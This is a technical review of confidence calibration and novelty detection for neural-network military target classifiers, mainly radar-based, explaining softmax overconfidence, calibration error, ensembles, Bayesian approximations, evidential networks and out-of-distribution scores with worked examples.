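# Uncertainty Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Learned Target Classifiers

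## What a target classifier's confidence score means

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and name objects of military interest, such as tanks, ships and aircraft, in sensor data. Much of the research concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radar echoes collected along a flight path and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dates the first complete system design to a 1993 proposal by Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. It divides the job into detection, which finds possible targets in a large scene, and classification, which assigns each one to a category. Since the 2010s, neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, have come to dominate both. A target classifier is a network trained this way to assign a sensor return to one of a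 fixed list of target classes.

Along with the class, the network outputs a confidence, the probability it gives to its top class. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Heim, 2022), a talk on Pentagon-funded work at Carnegie Mellon University, shows a photograph of an army vehicle labeled "Friendly Truck (0.9834 Confident)". Most people would read that as a 98% chance that the vehicle is a friendly truck, which is correct only if the classifier's past answers at 98% confidence were right about 98% of the time and the vehicle belongs to one of the trained classes. Either condition can fail without changing the displayed confidence. In a US Air Force test in 2021, a target classifier was confidently wrong. A weapon operator therefore needs to know whether a classifier can reliably signal that an input is novel, meaning unlike the data it learned from.

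### From an image to a list of probabilities

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers: brightness for a camera, echo strength for a radar. Successive layers turn the grid into a shorter list of numbers, the features, which respond to whatever patterns help to tell the trained classes apart. The last layer combines the features into one score per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class i is

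pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

If a classifier with three classes gives an image logits of 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for personnel carrier, softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Raising the tank logit from 4 to 6 increases its probability to 0.991. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many high-confidence errors to softmax's use of the fast-growing exponential function, because a small increase in a logit can change the output substantially.

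The probabilities always sum to one over the trained classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so scores of −4, −7 and −8 give the same 0.936 for tank, even though all three are low. An image that fits no class well can therefore receive high confidence if it fits one class less badly than the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs that is shown an airplane. If the airplane happens to share a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may label it with confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its confidence averaged 91%.

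Adding a class for "anything else" works when its training examples resemble the unfamiliar objects that later turn up, but nobody can collect those objects in advance. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

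### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Under perfect calibration, a prediction made with confidence p has probability p of being correct, for every value of p.

Nobody can check every level separately, because confidence varies continuously and a test set is finite. Researchers therefore sort the answers into groups of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each group's accuracy against its confidence: a perfectly calibrated classifier gives a diagonal line, and an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. Take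 100 answers from a target classifier:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ECE is 0.075 + 0.015 + 0 = 0.09. Although this average is modest, most of it comes from the answers at 0.95, the ones an operator is most likely to act on. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest single gap, which here is 0.15. Averaging can also hide errors within a group. If the 0.75 group holds equal numbers of trucks and tanks, and the classifier is right on every truck and half of the tanks, the gap is zero even though the confidence is too low for trucks and too high for tanks.

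Accuracy does not guarantee calibration. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older network with a modern 110-layer one on a standard set of photographs in 100 classes. The modern network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. They attribute this overconfidence to training, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one fitted constant. Calibration does not guarantee a useful score either. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated if it returns the base rates for every input. If 70% of the vehicles in a region are trucks, a program that answers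 "truck, 0.70" to every image has an ECE of zero, but its answers give the operator no information about the particular vehicle in front of him.

Calibration is always relative to some body of data. The correction methods that Guo and colleagues study assume that the data for training, adjusting the confidence and testing all come from the same distribution, which is hard to ensure in war.

### Changed conditions and unknown classes

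Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Two kinds of shift need different responses.

Covariate shift occurs when a known class looks different because conditions have changed. For example, a classifier may be trained on radar images of a tank taken at one depression angle (the angle at which the radar looks down) and then tested on images of the same tank taken at a steeper one. Zhou and colleagues explain that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes. Images of the same vehicle then vary more, and different vehicles become harder to tell apart. Articulation (such as a turned turret), camouflage and a new sensor can have the same effect. The SAR literature calls these changes "extended operating conditions", and classifiers that score very highly under standard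 test conditions often do worse under them.

An unknown class, or semantic shift, is an object that belongs to none of the trained classes, such as a sixth type of vehicle when the classifier has learned five. Researchers simulate this by leaving some classes out of training. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) describes a network trained on five target classes from MSTAR, a public American collection of radar images of military vehicles, with the remaining classes used as unknowns. Any class the network can assign to the unknowns is wrong. According to Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, existing recognition algorithms assume that training and use involve the same classes, which limits their value in the field.

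An operator would want the classifier to keep naming the tank at a steeper angle, because that tank still has a correct label, but its confidence should fall as much as its accuracy does. If accuracy at the new angle drops from 95% to 60%, average confidence should also drop to about 60%. Ovadia and colleagues set out the same ideal, that a model well calibrated on its training distribution should stay calibrated as the data shift. For the sixth vehicle, no confidence in any of the five classes is appropriate, and the operator needs the classifier to refuse to classify it.

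Low confidence is a poor substitute for that refusal. Heim illustrates the use of uncertainty with a simple rule for a robot. If the confidence in "friendly truck" is at least 0.5, the robot marks a friendly truck on the map. If it is lower, the robot marks an unknown vehicle and moves for a better view. The rule is sensible for a truck half hidden behind a wall. But if the classifier assigns 0.98 confidence to "friendly truck" for an enemy vehicle of a type it was not trained on, the robot marks the vehicle as a friendly truck and does not move for a better view.

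Researchers disagree about whether both kinds of shift count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) found agreement that an unknown class is OOD but no consensus on changed conditions, which some researchers leave out of their tests and others treat as something to flag. In the *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a detector should accept a blurry image of a dog if dogs are a known class. A claim that a method "detects OOD inputs" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of shift it was tested on.

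Inputs from unknown classes are called near OOD if they closely resemble the trained classes and far OOD if they plainly do not. For a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near, and handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near sets as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far sets as also differing in style, which makes them easier to detect. The boundary is partly a matter of convenience. With a thousand trained classes, Zhang and colleagues could no longer sort the sets by meaning, so they sorted them by how hard each set was for existing detectors. For a target classifier, a civilian lorry about the size of a military truck would be near OOD and a patch of radar noise would be far OOD, and the lorry is the more dangerous case.

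### Scoring a novelty detector

A novelty detector computes a novelty score for each input and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. The two usual measures of its quality are easiest to see in an invented example, with 100 known and 100 novel inputs sorted by how familiar the detector rates them:

| Familiarity | Known inputs | Novel inputs |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 |
| Middle | 35 | 15 |
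| Low | 5 | 80 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen known input rates as more familiar than a randomly chosen novel one; *In or Out?* (2023) counts ties as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. In the table, AUROC is 91%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of novel inputs that pass as known when the threshold lets through 95% of known inputs. In the table, that threshold lies between middle and low, and 20 of the 100 novel inputs pass, so FPR95 is 20%.

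That definition treats known inputs as the positive class, as Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) do in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead treat novel inputs as positive, so FPR95 is the share of known inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones. To catch 95 novel inputs in the table, the threshold must rise to between high and middle. At that threshold 40 known inputs raise an alarm, so the same detector now has an FPR95 of 40%. AUROC stays at 91% because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, reversing both the scores and the labels leaves it unchanged. Both conventions remain in use. Zhang and colleagues count novel inputs as positive, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*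 (2026) counts known ones. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same convention.

Neither measure reflects how rare novel objects are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is less suitable when one group far outnumbers the other. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 objects are novel. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, the detector in the table, which has an AUROC of 91%, flags 8 of the 10 novel objects and about 50 of the 990 familiar ones, so roughly six in seven flags would be false alarms.

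### Ambiguous inputs and missing knowledge

A classifier can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because it has learned too little. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two heads-or-tails questions. Uncertainty about the outcome of a coin toss is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness that remains even with the best possible model. Not knowing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that a dictionary can fix.

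If two vehicles' radar echoes look identical head-on at a given resolution, the uncertainty about which vehicle is present is aleatoric. More head-on images at that resolution would not reduce it, but a second sensor might. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature can separate classes that overlap without it, and *JUCAL* (2026) notes that further measurements can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on which sensors and classes are taken as fixed.

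The textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove, also needs a correction, because more data helps only if it comes from the right place. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem in which all training examples come from one place, where the labels are coin flips, but the question is about another place, where a hidden fact fixes the label. More examples from the first place leave the uncertainty at one full bit, however many are added, while a single example from the second removes it. Similarly, ten thousand more images of a tank at a familiar angle may reveal little about how it looks from a steeper one, which a single extra flight could show.

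Neither kind of uncertainty measures novelty directly. Li and colleagues stress that both concern which of the trained labels is correct, while a detector has to decide whether any of them is. If a network had unlimited images of its known classes, its epistemic uncertainty about its own parameters would shrink to zero, but unknown objects would be as common as before. A classifier with abundant data on ten vehicles may have almost no doubt about which of the ten an image shows, even when the image shows an eleventh.

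## How recalibration, ensembles and Bayesian approximations estimate confidence

The usual remedies for overconfidence keep the trained classes and change how probability is spread over them. If a classifier trained on ten vehicles is given an eleventh, the best output these methods can produce is a probability of 0.10 for each known vehicle, which an operator could take as "don't know". How close a method gets to this depends on what it computes from the input.

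### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the cheapest remedy. The engineer freezes the trained network and divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature T, before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)).

Logits of (4, 2, 0) give the top class a probability of 0.87. Dividing them by a temperature of T = 2 gives (2, 1, 0), and the top probability falls to 0.67. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal, and temperatures near zero push the top one towards 1. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the predicted class and the classifier's accuracy stay the same.

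The engineer chooses the T that minimises the cross-entropy on labelled images that the network did not train on. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. Suppose 100 such images all produce logits of (4, 2, 0), and the true class is the first in 67 cases, the second in 24 and the third in 9. The fitted temperature is very close to 2, because dividing the logits by 2 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which match the class frequencies. Guo and colleagues report that the search takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second. The method stores one extra number and adds practically no time per input.

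On their 110-layer network, temperature scaling, which fits only one number, cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling is more flexible and multiplies the logits by a full fitted matrix. With 100 classes it has over 10,000 parameters, and it overfitted the small calibration set, raising the ECE to 25.5%. It can also change which class scores highest. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the top-scoring class.

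Mattei and Loureiro also identify a problem that matters for target classifiers. If the network makes no mistakes on the calibration images, lowering the temperature T always improves the fit, because it raises the probability of the correct answers. The best temperature is then zero, which gives every answer 100% confidence. This can easily happen with a small calibration set. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), the best of three networks trained on the MSTAR radar images classified 98.4% of test images correctly. At that accuracy, a random calibration set of 50 images would contain no errors about 45% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never make a classifier more confident than it was.

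A temperature above 1 lowers confidence on every input, so a fixed confidence threshold will reject more novel inputs but also more known targets. The temperature T is fitted on familiar images only and then applied to every input. If an unknown vehicle produces logits of (8, 2, 0), dividing by 2 still leaves a confidence of 0.94. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how inputs rank by confidence, so it cannot improve the separation of known from novel inputs. With more classes the ranking can change, but the fitting procedure does not favour changes that improve separation. Some researchers let a second network choose a temperature for each input, but that network also has to learn from the available data.

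Ovadia and colleagues found that the calibration error of temperature-scaled networks grew markedly as images became more distorted.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities that several networks compute for each input. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks of the same design, each trained on all the data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they process the images. An optional step also trains each network on copies of the images altered slightly to raise its error, which smooths its probabilities around the training examples.

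Older ensemble methods trained each member on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made neural networks perform worse, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images.

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, memory and computation of one, though the networks can run in parallel. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one network misclassified 22.2% of the images, five together misclassified 19.1% and ten misclassified 18.7%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few networks. When memory is limited, as on a small drone, an engineer can train a single network to imitate the ensemble's averaged output.

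The average alone hides a difference that matters to an operator. Entropy measures how spread out a list of probabilities is: H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ), in units called nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equal. For M members with probabilities p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾ and average p̄, the entropy of the average splits in two:

H(p̄) = [H(p⁽¹⁾) + … + H(p⁽ᴹ⁾)] / M + disagreement.

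The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual members. The remainder, which is never negative, is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. Two members and two classes are enough to show how the parts behave:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
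| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two rows give the operator the same averaged answer. In the first row, each network assigns a fairly high probability to a different class, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the image. In the second row, both networks divide their probability between the classes, as they might for two vehicles that look alike head-on.

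Ideally, novel inputs fall in the first row. Training forces all members to agree on images like those in the training set, but nothing forces them to agree on other images. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks with different random starts reach entirely different solutions and make different predictions. Versions of one network saved along a single training run make similar predictions, even when their weights are far apart.

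A novel input can also fall in the third row. The ensemble's members share a design and a training set, so they may well learn the same features. If the echo from a gun barrel is the easiest way to tell the tanks from the trucks in the training set, all five networks will probably use it. They could then all classify an unfamiliar self-propelled gun as a tank, with no disagreement to reveal the error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw a harmless version of this when they tested an ensemble trained on handwritten digits with letters. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that looked less like digits, which are easier to detect.

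Researchers dispute whether disagreement between ensemble members adds anything to the uncertainty of a single network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, trained thirteen ensembles of five networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on familiar and shifted images. The shifted images came from new collections or had artificial distortions such as blur. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as in earlier studies. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement differed between familiar and shifted images by a few percentage points at most. The rise therefore came from each member becoming less certain, which could have been measured with one network. All the shifted images belonged to trained classes, so the result does not cover unknown classes.

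Their explanation starts from the Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities and the true answer, where lower is better. If the first class is correct, the members in the first row of the table score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82. The averaged answer (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.50, a gain of 0.32. For any ensemble, this gain equals the variance of the members' probabilities, another common measure of disagreement, so disagreement measures how much averaging helps on a given image. Abe and colleagues found that averaging helped most on broadly the same images that one larger network improved. On this account, high disagreement marks images that are hard for networks of that size, including many novel images but also difficult views of known targets.

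### Bayesian approximations

An ensemble uses a handful of weight settings that fit the training data. Bayesian inference would use every possible setting, each counted according to how plausible the data make it. It begins with a prior P(w), a distribution over the weights w chosen before training, and updates it with the training data D:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D).

The result is the posterior. The prediction for an input x is the average of the predictions from all weight settings, weighted by the posterior:

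P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | D) dw.

Far from the training data, many settings that explain the known images equally well should give conflicting answers, and the average should become uncertain.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a useful network. The term P(D) requires adding up P(D | w) P(w) over all settings of the weights. Even if each of a million weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 1,000,000 settings. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) add in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that the mathematical form of a network does not allow exact integration. Practical methods replace the posterior with something simpler.

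Exact Bayesian averaging would not solve the novelty problem either. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that it assumes the true model is among the candidates, and that it need not be robust when the data shift. For a target classifier, the assumption fails when an unknown class appears, because every candidate model divides all the probability among the trained classes. Priors are often chosen for convenience, and a poor choice can also produce unreasonable uncertainty.

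#### Variational inference

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In the method of Blundell and colleagues, Bayes by Backprop, every weight has a mean μ and a spread σ where an ordinary network has a single value. At each training step the algorithm draws a random number ε for every weight from a standard bell curve and sets the weight to μ + σε. It runs the network with these weights and computes the cost

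log q(w) − log P(w) − log P(D | w),

where q is the distribution that the means and spreads define. The algorithm then adjusts μ and σ by backpropagation, the usual method for training networks. The last term rewards settings that fit the training labels, and the first two together penalise straying from the prior. A weight that the labels pin down ends up with a narrow spread, while one that hardly affects the fit can keep a wide one.

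The method stores two numbers per weight, so it doubles the parameters. For each input, the classifier runs once with each of T sampled sets of weights and averages the results. Ye and colleagues trained their radar networks this way, applied the entropy split to the T runs and used the disagreement part to flag images of vehicles to which an adversary had attached a few extra radar reflectors. They set the threshold on a validation set in which half the images showed such reflectors. An operator facing a new kind of vehicle would not have such a set.

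Fort and colleagues suggest that variational methods tend to concentrate on a single solution, while separately trained networks spread over several. The usual variational approximation also treats the weights as independent, which they are not. Networks sampled from it are variations on one network, so their mistakes about an unfamiliar vehicle may be even more alike than those of an ensemble's members.

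#### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting by switching off a random selection of a network's units at every step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. The same image passes through the network T times with different units missing each time, and the classifier averages the outputs and measures their spread. Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout before every weight layer amounts to variational inference in a related probabilistic model, a deep Gaussian process, using a family of distributions in which columns of weights are randomly set to zero.

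A network trained with dropout needs no retraining or extra memory for this method, but it must process each image T times. Gal and Ghahramani got reasonable estimates from ten passes. In their best-known illustration, they gave a network trained on handwritten digits twelve images of a 1, each rotated a little further than the last. It labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. Over 100 passes on the images in the middle, the probability for the top class covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A single pass could have given a confident 5, but the spread across passes showed that the answer depended on which units were dropped.

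The activation function partly determines how the uncertainty behaves far from the data. When Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated a series of atmospheric measurements beyond its last date, the spread of predictions kept growing for a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The spread stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, yet engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance. An experiment by Gal and Ghahramani partly addresses this. With tanh units, dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave different uncertainty early in training but almost the same uncertainty by the end, which suggests that the learned weights compensate for the rate. However, all the passes still use subsets of one set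 of weights. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested networks trained on digits with images of letters, their dropout network gave high-confidence answers more often than their ensembles did.

#### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty in a network's weights after ordinary training. It places a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on their trained values, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the training loss's second derivatives. The distribution is wider in directions where the loss stays flatter, because the data constrain the weights less tightly there.

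Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) stress in *Laplace Redux* that an engineer can add a Laplace approximation to a pretrained network. The difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a million weights, that is a trillion entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each. Engineers can instead keep only the diagonal, approximate the matrix in blocks, or apply the method to the last layer alone. The last option, described in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), keeps all earlier weights fixed. A last layer that turns 512 features into ten class scores has 5,120 weights, and its full Hessian takes up about 100 megabytes.

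The effect on confidence is easiest to follow with two classes. Let m be the difference between the two logits, and let v be the variance that the uncertain weights produce in that difference for the input in question. The confidence becomes approximately

logistic( |m| / √(1 + πv/8) ), where logistic(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)).

With m = 4 and no weight uncertainty, confidence is 0.98. A variance of 1 lowers it to 0.97, and a variance of 50 lowers it to 0.71. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, whereas here the divisor is larger for inputs that depend on poorly determined weights. The division does not change the sign of m, so the predicted class stays the same.

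Placing a distribution over a network's weights helps most with extreme inputs. An ordinary ReLU network becomes more confident as an input moves away from the data in a fixed direction, because the logits keep growing. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves for two classes that a Gaussian distribution over the weights caps this confidence, even if it covers only the last layer. In the paper's small demonstration, the versions using a Laplace approximation were uncertain far from the training points, while the original network and its temperature-scaled version stayed confident.

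A ceiling below 1 can still be high. Moving an input ten times further out multiplies m by about 10 and v by about 100, so their ratio in the formula settles at a constant. Starting from m = 4 and v = 50, confidence settles at 0.71, but starting from m = 4 and v = 1, it settles at 0.998. An engineer can lower the ceiling by assuming a wider prior, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. In a companion paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) acknowledge that Bayesian ReLU networks can remain overconfident far from the data because the variance grows only with the square of the distance. They add a term whose variance grows with the cube, which drives far-away inputs to maximum uncertainty.

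Unknown vehicles seldom lie far away in this sense, and may resemble the known ones. The last-layer version can then fail to tell them apart, whatever the prior, because m and v depend only on the features that the frozen layers compute. If those layers compute the same features for a civilian lorry as for a military truck, the lorry receives exactly the truck's confidence.

### Evidential and Dirichlet networks

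Repeated passes and extra networks take time that a seeker or a small drone may not have. Evidential and Dirichlet networks aim to give a similar signal in one pass by predicting a distribution over class probabilities.

A Dirichlet distribution describes which lists of class probabilities are plausible, using one positive number per class, the concentration αᵢ. The expected probability of class i is αᵢ divided by the total α₀, and the larger the total, the more tightly the plausible lists cluster around that expectation. *An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing* (Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues, 2022) computes the concentrations from the logits as αᵢ = exp(zᵢ). The expected probabilities then equal the softmax output, while the total provides information that softmax discards.

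If three classes each have a concentration of 100, which corresponds to a logit of about 4.6, almost all the plausible lists of class probabilities lie close to one third for each class. This output amounts to certainty that the image is ambiguous. If each concentration is 1, from a logit of 0, the expected probabilities are again one third, but every possible list is equally likely, which is closer to having no idea. A novelty score can use the total concentration to distinguish the two cases.

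Ordinary training does not produce useful totals, so Gawlikowski and colleagues train the network on two sets of images at once. On known images, it learns to give high concentrations to a single class if the image is clear and to several if it is ambiguous. On a stand-in set of novel images, it learns to give very low concentrations. Only the softmax step of the network's design changes, and each input needs a single pass, but the method depends on having stand-in novel data.

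That data covers only a small part of what a classifier might meet. Gawlikowski and colleagues argue that it is needed only to draw a boundary around the known classes, after which the network can handle any novel data. The experiment by Li and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because their extra class missed objects unlike its training examples. A Dirichlet network also learns its boundary from examples, so it may similarly miss novel inputs that differ from them.

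Evidential deep learning uses the same distribution but treats the concentrations as counts of evidence. Each concentration is usually 1 plus the evidence that the network finds for that class, so an image with no evidence for any class gets a concentration of 1 for every class. DAIS, a British-American defence research alliance, proposed the method for target classifiers so that the classifiers could alert decision makers when conditions had changed too much for reliable answers. DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* reports that the method has detected out-of-distribution inputs in many applications. However, the initial tests used only simulated and academic data, and the alliance called for suitable military datasets.

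A common training loss for these networks gives a mathematical reason not to read the total as an amount of evidence. The loss is the squared error between the label and the probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. This average equals the squared error of the expected probabilities plus the variance of the distribution. Suppose a radar image comes from a tank half the time and from a truck the other half. Concentrations of (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give the correct expected probabilities of one half, but the loss is 0.60 for the first and 0.50 for the second, because the second distribution has almost no variance. For the same expected probabilities, a larger total therefore always lowers the loss, however few images there are, and only an added penalty limits the total.

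The designer chooses the strength of that penalty. If it applies equally to each image, the best total is the same whether the network was trained on ten such images or ten thousand, whereas a Bayesian posterior would narrow with more images. The total from an evidential network is better understood as a learned score, and only tests on unfamiliar vehicles can show whether it falls when one appears.

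## How a classifier detects novel inputs and abstains

Recalibration, ensembles and Bayesian approximations all produce probabilities over the trained classes. A novelty detector also lets the system abstain, by comparing each input's novelty score with a threshold. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) describes a radar classifier from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that works this way. The system gives its answer if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Papers differ on the sign of the score, but in the formulas here, a high score means a familiar input.

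### Scores read from the outputs

The simplest score is the confidence itself, the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = max pᵢ.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a network's highest softmax probability, its confidence, as a baseline for detecting novel inputs. They had found that novel inputs tend to receive lower confidence than known inputs that the network classifies correctly. They gave photographs of scenery to a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence on them was 72%, yet ranking all the images by confidence separated scenery from known classes with an AUROC of 95%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still describes this baseline as hard to beat.

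An engineer who uses this score is really asking whether the network is unsure which trained class fits best. A familiar vehicle can leave the network unsure, and an unfamiliar one can leave it sure. Three invented images show both errors:

| Image | Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tank, clear view | (9, 4, 2) | 0.99 | 9 | 9.01 |
| Known tank, two similar classes | (9, 9, 2) | 0.50 | 9 | 9.69 |
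| Unknown vehicle, weak match | (4, −1, −3) | 0.99 | 4 | 4.01 |

A confidence threshold of 0.8 would reject the second image and accept the third. The maximum logit, S(x) = max zᵢ, ranks all three sensibly because it keeps the size of the logits, which softmax discards. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed it for networks with hundreds of classes, which often spread their probability over several similar classes. On a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene, switching to the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76% to 86%. On a network with ten classes, the gain was only 0.14 points. A classifier of ten distinct vehicles would probably gain little, but one that separates variants of the same tank might gain more.

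The energy score combines all the logits:

S(x) = −E(x) = T · log( exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T) ),

where T is a temperature, usually 1. At that setting the sum is the denominator of softmax. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a real pair of images. A photograph from a trained class received a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number received 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. The formulas explain the difference, because at T = 1

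log(max pᵢ) = max zᵢ − S(x).

Familiar images tend to raise both terms on the right, so the subtraction cancels much of the signal.

Thresholding the energy tests how strongly the input excites the trained classes taken together. Liu and colleagues argue that the energy tracks how probable the input is under the training data, since training raises the logit of the correct class. But adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes its energy and leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss does not tie the energy to any particular level. Nor does the loss penalize high logits on vehicles outside the training set. Average logits can also differ between classes for reasons unrelated to the image. *TriScore* (2026) therefore subtracts each class's average logit on known data before computing the energy. This removes a fixed bias, but it does not help with an unknown vehicle that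 shares the tank's features and produces logits of (9, 4, 2), because every score in the table would then match the real tank's.

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps the softmax probability but changes the input and the temperature:

x̃ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ log max pᵢ(x; T) ), S(x) = max pᵢ(x̃; T).

The detector computes how the top probability responds to each pixel, shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it, and runs the network again on the altered image. The shift tends to raise the score of familiar images more than that of novel ones. The temperature serves a different purpose here than in calibration, and can be as high as 1,000. At that value every class probability is close to 1/n, and exp(a) ≈ 1 + a for small a, so the score before the pixel shift is roughly

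(1/n) · (1 + (max zᵢ − average zᵢ)/T).

The ranking then depends on how far the top logit stands above the average. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a score based on this gap, motivated by the observation that novel images tend to produce flatter logits, with a lower top value and higher values elsewhere. The first and third images in the table both have a gap of 4, so this score cannot separate them.

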